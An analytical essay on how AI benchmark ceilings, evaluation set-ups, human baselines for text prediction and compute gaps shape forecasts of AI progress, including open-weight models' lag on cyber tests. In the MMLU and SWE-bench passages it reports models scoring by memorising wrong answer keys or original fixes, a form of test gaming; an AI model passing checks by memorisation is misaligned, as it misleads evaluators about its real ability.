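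The answer key omits the right answer to some questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, for unclear wording, garbled options, wrong keys, and questions with no correct answer or more than one. They found problems in more than 9 percent of the sample. After weighting subjects by size, they estimated that 6.49 percent of the whole test is faulty.

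Error rates vary widely by subject. In virology, 57 percent of the questions checked had errors, most commonly a wrong answer key. Ten leading models scored between 55 and 60 percent on the full set of virology questions, but between 86 and 93 percent on the questions without errors. A forecaster using the original scores would have seen at least 40 points still to gain, when the real figure was between 7 and 14.

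A model can still score on a faulty question. It may guess what an unclear question was meant to ask, or it may have memorised the wrong answer key from its training data. Gema and colleagues suspected memorisation in law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. MMLU's real ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 93.5 percent, if every faulty question is marked wrong, to 100 percent. A system that answered all the sound questions correctly and guessed at random on the others would average 95.1 percent.

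| Assumed MMLU ceiling | GPT-4's gap (86.4%) | o3's gap (92.9%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 13.6 | 7.1 | 48% |
| 95.1% | 8.7 | 2.2 | 75% |
| 93.5% | 7.1 | 0.6 | 92% |

Between GPT-4 and o3, OpenAI's models closed about half of the remaining gap if it includes the 6.5 points of suspect questions, or nearly all of it if those points are excluded. The suspect questions would hardly have mattered for GPT-3, whose gap was 56 points, but they could account for almost half of GPT-4's gap and more than nine tenths of o3's.

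A ceiling set too high makes steady progress look like a slowdown, and for bad questions the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let $G$ be the part of the gap that a better system could close, and $b$ the points that bad questions put out of reach. A step that closes a fraction $f$ of $G$ appears to close only

$$f_{\text{measured}} = \frac{fG}{G+b}.$$

If $f$ is 50 percent and $b$ is 5 points, the measured fraction is 44 percent when 40 real points remain, 33 percent when 10 remain, and 8 percent when one remains.

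Harder tests can have more errors because fewer people can check them. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems. If the same share of Tier 4 problems had errors, and every error made a correct answer count as wrong, the highest possible Tier 4 score before the correction would have been 58 percent. The leading score in May, 48 percent, would then have been 10 points below the maximum instead of 52. This is an extreme case because many errors in a problem don't change its answer.

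Faulty questions also tend to be concentrated among those that models get wrong, which are the questions a late-stage forecast depends on. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. It examined the 138 problems that its models often failed, 27.6 percent of the set, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark, so a system that wrote only correct code might score no more than 84 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a faulty test that rejects other correct fixes, so a score above 84 percent might reflect memorization as much as skill.

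Auditors can be wrong too. Gema and colleagues had three people independently check five of the most error-prone subjects, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on whether a question was faulty at all ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic. The estimated ceiling of 93.5 percent therefore has a margin of error, which can easily exceed the 0.6-point gap between that ceiling and o3's score.

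### The same model with two set-ups

Even with a sound test and an agreed human level, the score depends on how the model is run. On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize's tests gave GPT-6 Astra scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The higher score used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context as it works. The lower score used ARC Prize's standard harness, and ARC Prize treats it as the one to use when comparing models.

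Mixing scores from the two set-ups in one series would make a forecast unreliable. Suppose an earlier model had scored 30 percent with the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra would then have closed 47 percent of the remaining gap, or 99.9 percent if the forecaster used the second score. That higher score may be the better guide to what customers can get from the model with the right software, but the forecaster needs earlier scores from a similar set-up before extrapolating from it.

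The comparison also depends on spending. OpenAI's o3 preview scored 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task and 88 percent at an estimated $20,000. The volunteers on the harder ARC-AGI-2 solved about 16 puzzles per session and were paid no more than about $14 per solved puzzle. If human level means the same accuracy at the same price, the o3 preview was much further from it than on accuracy alone.

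## How far are language models from humans at predicting text?

Predicting text avoids the problem of faulty answer keys, because the right answer is whatever word the writer used next. Developers also first train language models on this task, and loss falls more regularly with scale than benchmark scores do. But human performance is harder to measure here than on any of the tests above. No person can give a probability for every possible next token, so researchers have to estimate human loss indirectly. In 2020, one reading of the estimates implied that GPT-3 would need two million times as much compute to match people, while another implied that it was already better than them.

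### Loss with and without a floor

A scaling law for loss can leave out the floor, as Kaplan and colleagues' does, or include it, as the Chinchilla law does:

$$L = AC^{-a} \qquad \text{or} \qquad L = E + AC^{-a}.$$

Here $E$ is the floor and $A$ is a constant. In the first form, with an exponent $a$ of 0.048, each tenfold step cuts the whole loss by about 10 percent. In the second, with the Chinchilla exponents, each tenfold step cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 30 percent.

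The larger closing fraction doesn't mean faster progress. In Vance's version of the Chinchilla law, the loss at 10<sup>22</sup> operations is 2.14 and the floor is 1.69, so the loss can fall by only 0.45. Closing 30 percent of that gap lowers the loss by 0.13, or 6 percent of the total, which is a smaller reduction than the law without a floor predicts.

### Gwern's forecast

Gwern used the floor-free law in 2020 to estimate how much compute a model would need to predict text as well as a person. With $C$ in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations), the law is

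$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}.$$

GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. Gwern assumed that human level was about half of that, 0.86, and calculated that reaching it would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. An exact half, 0.867, gives 1.9 million, so rounding the target down by less than 1 percent raised the estimate by 18 percent.

*Where is human level on text prediction? (GPTs task)*, a LessWrong discussion, gives two estimates of when a model could be trained with 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the compute behind the largest projects kept doubling every 3.4 months, the increase would take 22 doublings, or 6.3 years, and arrive in 2027, which Gwern thought a little unlikely. (The correct figure is 21 doublings, which would take a few months less.) The second estimate is based on cost. GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, so the larger model would have cost about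 $10 trillion in 2020. If better hardware and algorithms halved the cost of a given performance every 16 months, the price would fall to $1 billion in 2038.

The assumed growth in compute was somewhat too fast. At fivefold a year, compute doubles in a little over five months, so 21 doublings take nine years instead of six. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is about half of those 21 doublings.

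The missing floor is a more serious problem, because if the floor for this kind of text is above 0.86, no amount of compute will reach the target.

The human level is worse still, because it seems to rest on a confusion of units.

### Characters, tokens, bits and nats

Estimates of human prediction go back to Claude Shannon, who had people guess the next character of a passage. From their guesses, he estimated that printed English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses 0.7 as the human figure. Gwern explained elsewhere that he deliberately rounded down because the experiments probably underestimated what people can do, since they used narrow kinds of text and gave people little practice.

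GPT-3's 1.73, however, is in nats per token. To convert it, divide by 0.693 to get bits, and then by the average number of characters in a token:

$$\text{bits per character} = \frac{\text{nats per token}}{0.693 \times \text{characters per token}}.$$

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion calculated that GPT-3 scores 0.62 bits per character, assuming four characters per token, and compared this with a published human range of 0.65 to 1.10. By that comparison, GPT-3 had already passed human level, but Gwern still thought it was well short.

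The table gives the compute at which the floor-free law reaches several candidates for human level, again with four characters per token.

| Assumed human level (bits per character) | The same in nats per token | Compute needed, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.3 (top of Shannon's range) | 3.60 | one four-millionth |
| 1.0 | 2.77 | 1/18,000 |
| 0.7 (Gwern's figure) | 1.94 | one tenth |
| 0.6 (bottom of Shannon's range) | 1.66 | 2.4 times |
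| 0.31 (half of GPT-3's loss) | 0.86 | 2.2 million times |

Gwern's figure of 0.7 implies that GPT-3 had more than enough compute to overtake people, and the forecast's target is about half of Shannon's lowest estimate. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also mixes up bits and nats when it says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss of 3.3. That loss is in bits and equals 2.3 nats, so the fall to 1.73 is about a quarter.

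The table also shows why no date deserved much trust. Shannon's range is only 0.6 to 1.3, but because the exponent is so small (0.048), it corresponds to a ten-millionfold range in compute.

Converting the units doesn't make the comparison sound either, because Shannon's volunteers and GPT-3 were predicting different texts. Differences between tokenizers matter much less. On one large sample of web text, GPT-3's tokenizer averages 4.4 characters per token and another common one averages 4.2. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token for Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories from Reddit. That is nearly 50 percent higher than GPT-3's 1.73, but it doesn't show that Llama, a far newer model, is worse at English. Zhong and colleagues also found that loss varies with genre, from low for children's stories to high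 for modern poetry.

The Chinchilla floor of 1.69 is easy to misread in the same way. It is in nats per token, so it can't be compared directly with 0.7. At 4.2 characters per token, it equals 0.58 bits per character, slightly below Shannon's range, so it doesn't imply that models must remain far worse than people. The floor is the constant that best fitted the losses of one family of models on one collection of text. It is not a human score, because no person took part in the study. It may be close to the true unpredictability of that text, but it may also include patterns that are learnable in principle but that this kind of model would never learn. In that case, a different design could go below it.

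A 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro gave humans a perplexity of 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 12 means being as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among 12 equally likely words. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced the 12 to its source and rejected it because the two numbers came from different collections of text and nobody had measured the human one. An earlier team had estimated it by asking people to rate how human various sentences seemed, fitting a cubic curve to the ratings of some weak language models, and extending the curve far beyond the best of them to the point where text would seem fully human.

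### People play the model's game

In the first experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, 60 people guessed the next token in random passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. After each guess, a website showed them the right answer and they guessed the token after that. The participants were staff and advisers of the researchers' lab or members of a Facebook group. They earned $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses in total.

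The human players guessed correctly 29 percent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time on the same data, and a model about 1,400 times smaller, with 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice made little visible difference. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent.

Accuracy on the single best guess isn't what developers train models for, so the second experiment tried to measure human loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can say which of two tokens is likelier and by how much. That is enough in principle. Call a person's probability for the true next token $h(y)$. Because all the probabilities add up to one,

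$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x h(x)/h(y)}.$$

Suppose someone considers three tokens possible, and thinks each of the two wrong ones is half as likely as the right one. The ratios are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 2, so the probability of the right one is 1/2. To avoid asking about all 50,000 tokens, Shlegeris and colleagues drew the alternatives from GPT-2 small, which mostly produces plausible ones, and weighted the answers to correct for this selection. Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons. The researchers tested other language models with the same procedure, and people scored worse than GPT-2 small.

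This second result is less reliable than the first. The comparisons covered only 120 passages. Participants had to choose among 11 fixed probabilities, some found the scoring rule confusing, and people scored worse if their stated confidence didn't match their accuracy. Shlegeris and colleagues say that part of the high human perplexity probably reflects poor calibration rather than poor knowledge of language. The first version of their paper also concluded that people did worse than a model with only two layers, but the peer-reviewed version drops that conclusion. It adds a check on tokens that are whole words, 62 percent of the total, where the gap in accuracy between people and models is considerably smaller. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from people's unfamiliarity with the text fragments that tokenizers produce.

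Another fair objection is that the people were beginners. Go programs were called superhuman after they beat players who had trained for years, and nobody has trained that long at guessing tokens. The participants didn't improve over five hours, but that is weak evidence about how well they would do after five years of practice. Still, the people were 27 points less accurate, which is a large gap, and Shlegeris and colleagues thought it very unlikely that even the best people could beat models much bigger than the small ones in their tests. They also cite an earlier study in which 50 people, with their guesses pooled, correctly predicted 28 percent of the next words in a podcast transcript, while GPT-2 predicted 36 percent.

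Reading research supports the same conclusion without asking anyone to guess. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists compare reading times with the probabilities that language models assign. For years, better models matched human readers better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes how this reversed in studies from around 2022 on. As models improve, their probabilities fit reading times less well, because they assign high probabilities to many words that still slow people down. These words include names. Few readers know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, for example, but a large model gives "Tupelo" a high probability in that sentence.

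Oh and Linzen attribute the difference to memory. A child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3's training data contained up to 15 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. Models also keep an exact record of everything earlier in the passage, so when a text repeats itself, they, unlike people, predict the repeated part with near certainty.

By this metric, language models are ahead of humans, whereas Gwern extrapolated from a gap in which humans were ahead. Small models had already reached human level before anyone tried to forecast when that would happen.

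### Why this didn't make GPT-3 human-level

The person who started the LessWrong discussion had suspected that a model would need human-level general intelligence to predict internet text as well as a person, and so worried about when a model would do it. They wrote that this idea was more or less refuted if GPT-3 was already superhuman at prediction, and the later experiments suggest that GPT-3 was.

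Part of the explanation is that predicting and writing are different tasks. A person needs only one reasonable continuation to write sensibly, but a model has to spread its probability correctly over all of them to predict well, including those that depend on spelling habits, stock phrases or the names of obscure towns. People neglect most of these details, which account for much of the loss.

In an example from *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a model that guesses at random whether to call Janelle "he" or "she" makes mistakes no reader could miss, but learning to get the pronoun right every time would lower its average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Forgetting that someone in the story has died raises the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Knowing place names can easily lower the loss by more than that, so a model can beat people on average loss while still making errors that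 no person would.

### How much text does it take to tell a model from a person?

Matching the people who wrote the text in these experiments is much harder than matching the people who guessed it. If the floor $E$ is the true unpredictability of human text, a model at the floor would write exactly as people do. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI based a forecast known as the Direct Approach on this idea in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). A model never reaches the floor, but it can get close enough that a judge would need a very long sample to tell its writing from a person's.

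Write the loss as $L = E + D$, where $D$ is the excess loss. In information theory $D$ has a second meaning. It is the average evidence, per token of human text, that a person and not the model wrote it. Imagine an ideal judge who knows the exact probability of every token under both sources. The judge starts at even odds, adds up the evidence token by token, and stops at 90 percent confidence either way, when the odds are 9 to 1. The logarithm of 9 is 2.2. The judge is right nine times in ten, so the average evidence at the stopping point is $0.9 \times 2.2 - 0.1 \times 2.2$, or about 1.76. At $D$ per token, collecting it takes

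$$k = \frac{1.76\,s}{D}$$

tokens, where $s$ is 1 for the ideal judge. Real judges miss most of the evidence, and Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a slowdown factor $s$ greater than 1.

Since $k$ is inversely proportional to $D$, the length of convincing text grows geometrically as excess loss falls geometrically, much as the time horizon lengthens when the error per step falls. Under the Chinchilla law, each tenfold increase in compute makes the convincing text 42 percent longer, so doubling its length takes 90 times the compute.

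| Training compute (operations) | Excess loss (nats per token) | Tokens needed by the ideal judge | Tokens needed by a judge 50 times slower |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.45 | 4 | 200 |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (Grok 4) | 0.085 | 21 | 1,000 |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 0.027 | 66 | 3,300 |
| 10<sup>35</sup> | 0.0045 | 390 | 19,000 |

A forecast requires deciding how long a convincing text must be before the model could do the work of the people it imitates. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program whose moves a grandmaster can't tell from another grandmaster's until move 250. Most games end well before that, so the program probably plays at least about as well as a grandmaster. For AI that would transform the economy, they collected guesses from Epoch AI's staff. The 15th and 85th percentiles were about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens for the length, and about 10 and 290 for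 the slowdown.

With those inputs, the formula gives a median of about 10<sup>35</sup> operations, which is 200 million times the estimate for Grok 4. It gives a 70 percent chance that the answer lies between 10<sup>28</sup> and 10<sup>42</sup>. Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted the distribution upward because it included amounts of compute that developers had already used by 2023 without transformative effects. They call the result a soft upper bound because a system can be competent without resembling a person, as when a Go program plays very well in a style that no one would mistake for a human's.

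Barnett and Besiroglu describe the estimate as highly speculative, and its range of 14 orders of magnitude supports that description. They consider the required length the largest uncertainty. They also had no measurements of the slowdown, though they propose measuring it with an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90 percent sure who wrote it.

The method is also very sensitive to the floor, the true unpredictability of the text, which no one knows to two decimal places. At 10<sup>35</sup> operations, the predicted excess loss is 0.0045. If the floor is 1.68 instead of 1.69, the excess never falls below 0.01, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 never needs more than about 8,800 tokens. No model at any scale could then meet the median requirement of about 21,000 tokens.

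Another weakness of the formula is that it uses training loss, which measures how unlikely human text is under the model. The judge reads the model's output, so what matters is how unlikely that output is as human writing, and the two can differ enormously. For example, a model could write exactly like a person except that 1 percent of its tokens are ones no person would ever write. Its excess loss would be only 0.01, so the formula predicts that the slow judge would need 8,800 tokens to identify it. In fact, the judge could identify it after about 100.

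### Does lower loss bring useful ability fast enough?

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had read tens of thousands of language-model samples, was struck by failures of this kind. One GPT-3 sample in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nostalgebraist, 2021) starts as an accurate encyclopedia article on a Harry Potter film. Dumbledore dies in the plot summary but is alive in hospital a little later, and the text ends as a cheerful film review. In nostalgebraist's experience, bigger models wrote for longer before failing like this, but their failures were just as bad.

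In the post, nostalgebraist accepts most of the case for scaling: loss will keep falling with more compute and data, it could fall to the true unpredictability of text, and a model that reached that floor would have a large share of all human abilities, since the text includes textbooks, translations and arguments between economists. But nostalgebraist disputes the speed, because none of those claims implies that a feasible increase in compute makes a model noticeably more capable. The abilities people care about might need one more tenfold increase in compute, or a hundred more. They might even emerge only when loss is so close to the floor that the remaining difference is too small to detect without a much larger test set.

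This is logically right, and it applies to every forecast in this section, because a guess about human loss doesn't show how loss relates to ability. The Direct Approach tries to show that relation, and its estimate of 42 percent more convincing text per tenfold step is close to what nostalgebraist described seeing.

The evidence that scaling had added little by 2021 was weaker. On most tasks, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task. But as nostalgebraist argues in the post, prompting can badly underestimate what a model can do, so the comparison can't show that the larger model had gained nothing. When publishing the draft, nostalgebraist added that some claims no longer seemed right, and mentioned early BIG-bench results in which some abilities improved sharply at around 100 billion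 parameters.

The post's forecast has done badly. It expected later models to be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and to remain weak at abstract reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's 97.6 percent on research-level mathematics problems. The length of useful work that models can do has also grown much faster than the length of convincing text in the Direct Approach. METR's 50 percent horizon went from about four minutes for GPT-4 to around 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol by its standard method, which is more than seven doublings. At 90 times the compute per doubling, that growth would have taken more than 10<sup>14</sup> times as much compute. Developers achieved it with far less, partly by training models in ways that next-token loss doesn't measure, such as rewarding them for solving problems. So the pessimistic forecast was wrong, but we can't conclude that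 lower loss alone would have been enough to produce these gains.

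## Will low-budget models catch up with the leading ones?

The same mathematics applies to the gap between two AI developers, one that keeps spending more on compute and one that can't. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms, so even the poorer developer's models improve every year. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that diminishing returns will eventually erase most of the richer developer's lead. A year later, Fogelson and colleagues, including all three, showed that this conclusion depends on how one scores the models.

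### A lead that grows, peaks and fades

Suppose the two developers start level and the reducible loss of both follows the same power law with exponent $\alpha$. Effective compute grows by a factor of $a$ each year for the developer with a fixed budget, and by a larger factor $b$ for the one whose spending grows. If both start with a reducible loss of $R_0$, the difference between their losses after $t$ years is

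$$\Delta L(t) = R_0\left(a^{-\alpha t} - b^{-\alpha t}\right).$$

This is the difference between two decaying exponentials. It is zero at the start, because the developers are level, and approaches zero again at the end, because both are close to the floor. Setting its derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln(b/a)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln b}{\ln a}\right).$$

Fogelson and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.36-fold, algorithms become 2.8 times more efficient, and the leading developers triple their investment. Multiplying the first two rates gives $a = 3.8$, and including the third gives $b = 11.4$. If halving the reducible loss takes 90 times the compute, $\alpha$ is 0.154 and the gap peaks after about 3.5 years.

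| Years since the two were level | Leader's spending, relative to the fixed budget | Difference in loss, as a share of the starting reducible loss | Time since the leader was at the other's present level |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3× | 13% | 5 months |
| 3.5 | 47× | 22% | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 59,000× | 10% | 4.5 years |
| 20 | 3.5 billion× | 1.6% | 9 years |

The last two columns move in opposite directions after the peak. The developer with the fixed budget continues indefinitely to fall about five months further behind each year, but the difference in loss shrinks because the leader gains less from each successive year of progress.

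A smaller exponent delays the peak without changing its height. With an exponent of 0.057, from the older scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, the peak comes after nearly ten years. In the final row, a leader that started with $1,000 would have to spend $3.5 trillion in year 20, which nobody could afford. But convergence doesn't depend on the leader keeping up that pace. When Gundlach and colleagues modelled investment growth slowing or stopping after five years, the gap in loss changed little.

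People who only want to run a model catch up much faster than those who want to train one. The calculation assumes that the size of model a user can run for a fixed price grows ninefold a year. Under the Chinchilla study's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, a model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, so ninefold growth in size corresponds to 81-fold growth in training compute. The leaders' training compute grows more slowly than that, so under this assumption users can soon afford to run the best model available. This leaves out what the developer charges and whether it offers the model to the public.

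Gundlach and colleagues' data support the result for running models better than the one for training them. On MMLU-Pro, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed the gap with the best models at any price. For training, they had to use parameter counts as a stand-in for compute. The gap between small models and the best ones seemed to stay constant or widen, but they call that evidence inconclusive.

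### Scores with a maximum and scores without one

The argument depends on loss having a floor, so Fogelson and colleagues asked which other scores would show the gap closing. They write the score as a function $P(C)$ of effective compute and assume that this function is smooth, never falls as compute rises, and is the same for both developers.

If $P$ has a maximum, the gap between the two developers' scores always shrinks toward zero. $P$ never falls as compute grows and can't exceed its maximum, so it must approach a limit. Both scores approach that same limit as long as both developers' compute keeps growing exponentially, even at different rates.

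A score without a maximum can converge too, but only if it grows extremely slowly. The dividing line is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If both developers start with compute $C_0$, the gap on a score equal to $\ln\ln C$ is

$$\ln\ln(b^tC_0) - \ln\ln(a^tC_0) = \ln\!\left(\frac{t\ln b+\ln C_0}{t\ln a+\ln C_0}\right) \longrightarrow \ln\!\left(\frac{\ln b}{\ln a}\right).$$

With the growth rates above, this gap settles at 0.6. The gap falls to zero if and only if the score $P(C)$ grows more slowly than $\ln\ln C$, meaning that $P(C)/\ln\ln C$ goes to zero. The proof assumes that the slope of $P$ against $\ln\ln C$ eventually only rises or only falls, which excludes scores that alternate forever between spurts and plateaus.

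Hardly any unbounded score in use grows as slowly as $\ln\ln C$, where $C$ is compute. Going from 10<sup>25</sup> operations to 10<sup>50</sup> raises $\ln\ln C$ only from 4.05 to 4.75. On a score that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, such as the number of nines in a system's reliability, the gap widens by the same amount each year. On a score that follows a rising power law, such as time horizon in the simple model of independent errors, the gap widens exponentially.

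Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's data. They start both developers at GPT-4's release in March 2023 and let the leader's 50 percent horizon double every seven months. The other developer's horizon follows the same path at 55 percent of the speed, the ratio implied by the growth rates above. The table gives the leader's advantage, computed from their constants.

| Years after GPT-4 | Advantage in 50% time horizon | Advantage in success on one-hour tasks | Advantage in success on four-hour tasks |
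|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2.8 hours | 32 points | 29 points |
| 5 | 35 hours | 26 points | 47 points |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 3 points | 8 points |

The gap between the same two developers widens in the first column and narrows in the other two. The leader's advantage also peaks later and higher on four-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks, so someone who tests models on harder work would see the leader ahead for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar delay when they counted a task as complete only if a model got several MMLU questions right.

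Fogelson and colleagues note that these estimates are stylized. Horizons have also recently doubled faster than every seven months. A shorter doubling time would change the dates but not which columns converge.

### What a constant lag does to the gap

Researchers usually measure the gap between developers in months. They take a model, find when the leading developers first had one about as good, and report the time in between. This lag can stay the same while the gap in scores grows or shrinks, because the gap in scores is the amount the leader improved during the lag.

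Suppose one developer always trails another by four months. The next table uses three rates of progress from earlier sections: the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, the remaining gap on a fixed test shrinks by 18 percent a month, and the time horizon doubles every four months. The leader starts at 60 percent on the test and has a time horizon of two hours.

| | Gap on the capabilities index | Gap on the fixed test | Gap in time horizon |
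|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Now | 4.7 points | 48 points | 1 hour |
| After one year | 4.7 points | 4.5 points | 8 hours |
| After two years | 4.7 points | 0.4 points | 64 hours |

A headline about any one of these columns could announce a stable gap, a vanishing one or a widening one.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most measurements of the lag compare closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of three months on its capabilities index between January 2023 and October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points.

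Those last two figures don't quite match, because at 14 points a year the leaders take nearly seven months to gain 8 points. The mismatch comes mostly from Epoch AI's lenient rule for catching up. Epoch AI re-estimates the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. When it requires the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rises to six months. Epoch AI says both estimates may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

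The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Lags measured only at release therefore understate the typical wait. They ranged from 64 to 175 days for the major models Raschka lists.

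Measuring the gap in months has one advantage over measuring it in points, because months account for how fast the leaders' scores rise on each index. Raschka gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 368, a difference of 8 percent. On Artificial Analysis' other index, the same two models score 47 and 65, a difference of 28 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Neither percentage means much unless we also know how fast the leaders are improving on that index.

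Extrapolating the lag is no more reliable than extrapolating a score. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on a single benchmark and predicted that it would reach zero around 3 December. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. The post was partly a joke, and it warned that one benchmark gives only partial evidence.

#### Cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The best open-weight model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. It matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 tasks that each test a specific skill. AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as a model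 released almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results, because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of cyber skill or planning ability. With that caveat, a longer lag on longer tasks might suggest that open-weight developers are further behind in sustained work than in single skills.

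The narrower gap may not last either. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before those jumps. A joint test by British and American government institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found the later Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. Lags can be long in other subjects too, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports one of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

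#### Do these lags test the theory?

The measured lags of open-weight models are only weak evidence on this question, because the leading open-weight developers don't have fixed budgets. In the model above, a developer that froze its spending at GPT-4's release would have been 1.6 years behind by autumn 2026. The measured lags are much shorter and have no steady upward trend, which is what we would expect if the poorer developer's effective compute grew about as fast as the leader's. If effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year, a constant four-month lag means the leader has 2.3 times as much of it, and a constant seven-month lag means the leader has four times as much.

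The disadvantage in raw compute seems to be larger. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the capabilities index. Shared algorithmic progress of 2.8-fold a year would make up for only a factor of 1.6 over that time. If the estimates are roughly right, Moonshot had some other source of efficiency. One candidate is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, though several Chinese developers deny relying on it. Distillation would help followers keep up with a leader but not overtake one, and neither paper's model includes it.

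### What could keep the gap open

The theorem about bounded scores gives no date for convergence. A gap that will eventually close can first widen for years, and a company or government may care mainly about those years. If compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, with a higher power for the leader, bounded scores still converge, but later. Even slower growth could change the result, especially for unbounded scores. A slowdown in the leader's spending would narrow the compute gap.

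If only rank matters, the leader in the first table would still win every contract in year 20, even though its advantage would be too small for most users to notice.

Leading developers may also keep their best algorithms and data secret. Fogelson and colleagues reply that the low-budget developer still catches up in the long run as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. This is correct if secrets only multiply effective compute. But if the leader has data that the other developer can't get, their models may level off at different scores, such as 98 and 90 percent, and the low-budget developer then won't catch up. The proof doesn't apply to this case because it uses the same function $P$ for both developers.

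Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument extends to newer training methods. In their account, models converge because they approach the fixed distribution of human text, and the skills left to learn become rarer. But models that learn from trial and error or from their own output aren't confined to that distribution. A tiny difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability. For example, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict sums correctly, but this barely lowers its loss because sums make up very little of the text on the internet. In adversarial settings, a stronger system can deliberately look for situations its opponent handles badly.

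### Export controls

American controls on advanced chips are based on the assumption that restricting a rival's compute will limit what its AI systems can do. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute alone may not stop leading capabilities from spreading. They suggest that governments either greatly expand their capacity to monitor AI systems or regulate something else, such as data, algorithms or research breakthroughs. They describe the period before the gap closes as a "governance window" in which a few organisations can study powerful systems and develop safeguards, though it also lets a small group accumulate power.

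Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on whether what matters is bounded. If it is unbounded, controls can preserve a lasting advantage. If it is bounded, controls only delay the rival, provided that the rival's effective compute keeps growing exponentially.

The later the leader reaches a capability, the longer a developer on a fixed budget takes to catch up to it. With the growth rates above, that developer reaches any given level 1.8 times as long after the split as the leader does. A capability that the leader reaches after two years takes the other developer 3.6 years, a delay of 1.6 years. One that the leader reaches after five years takes 9.1 years, a delay of just over four. Defenders can use the delay to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools without safeguards.

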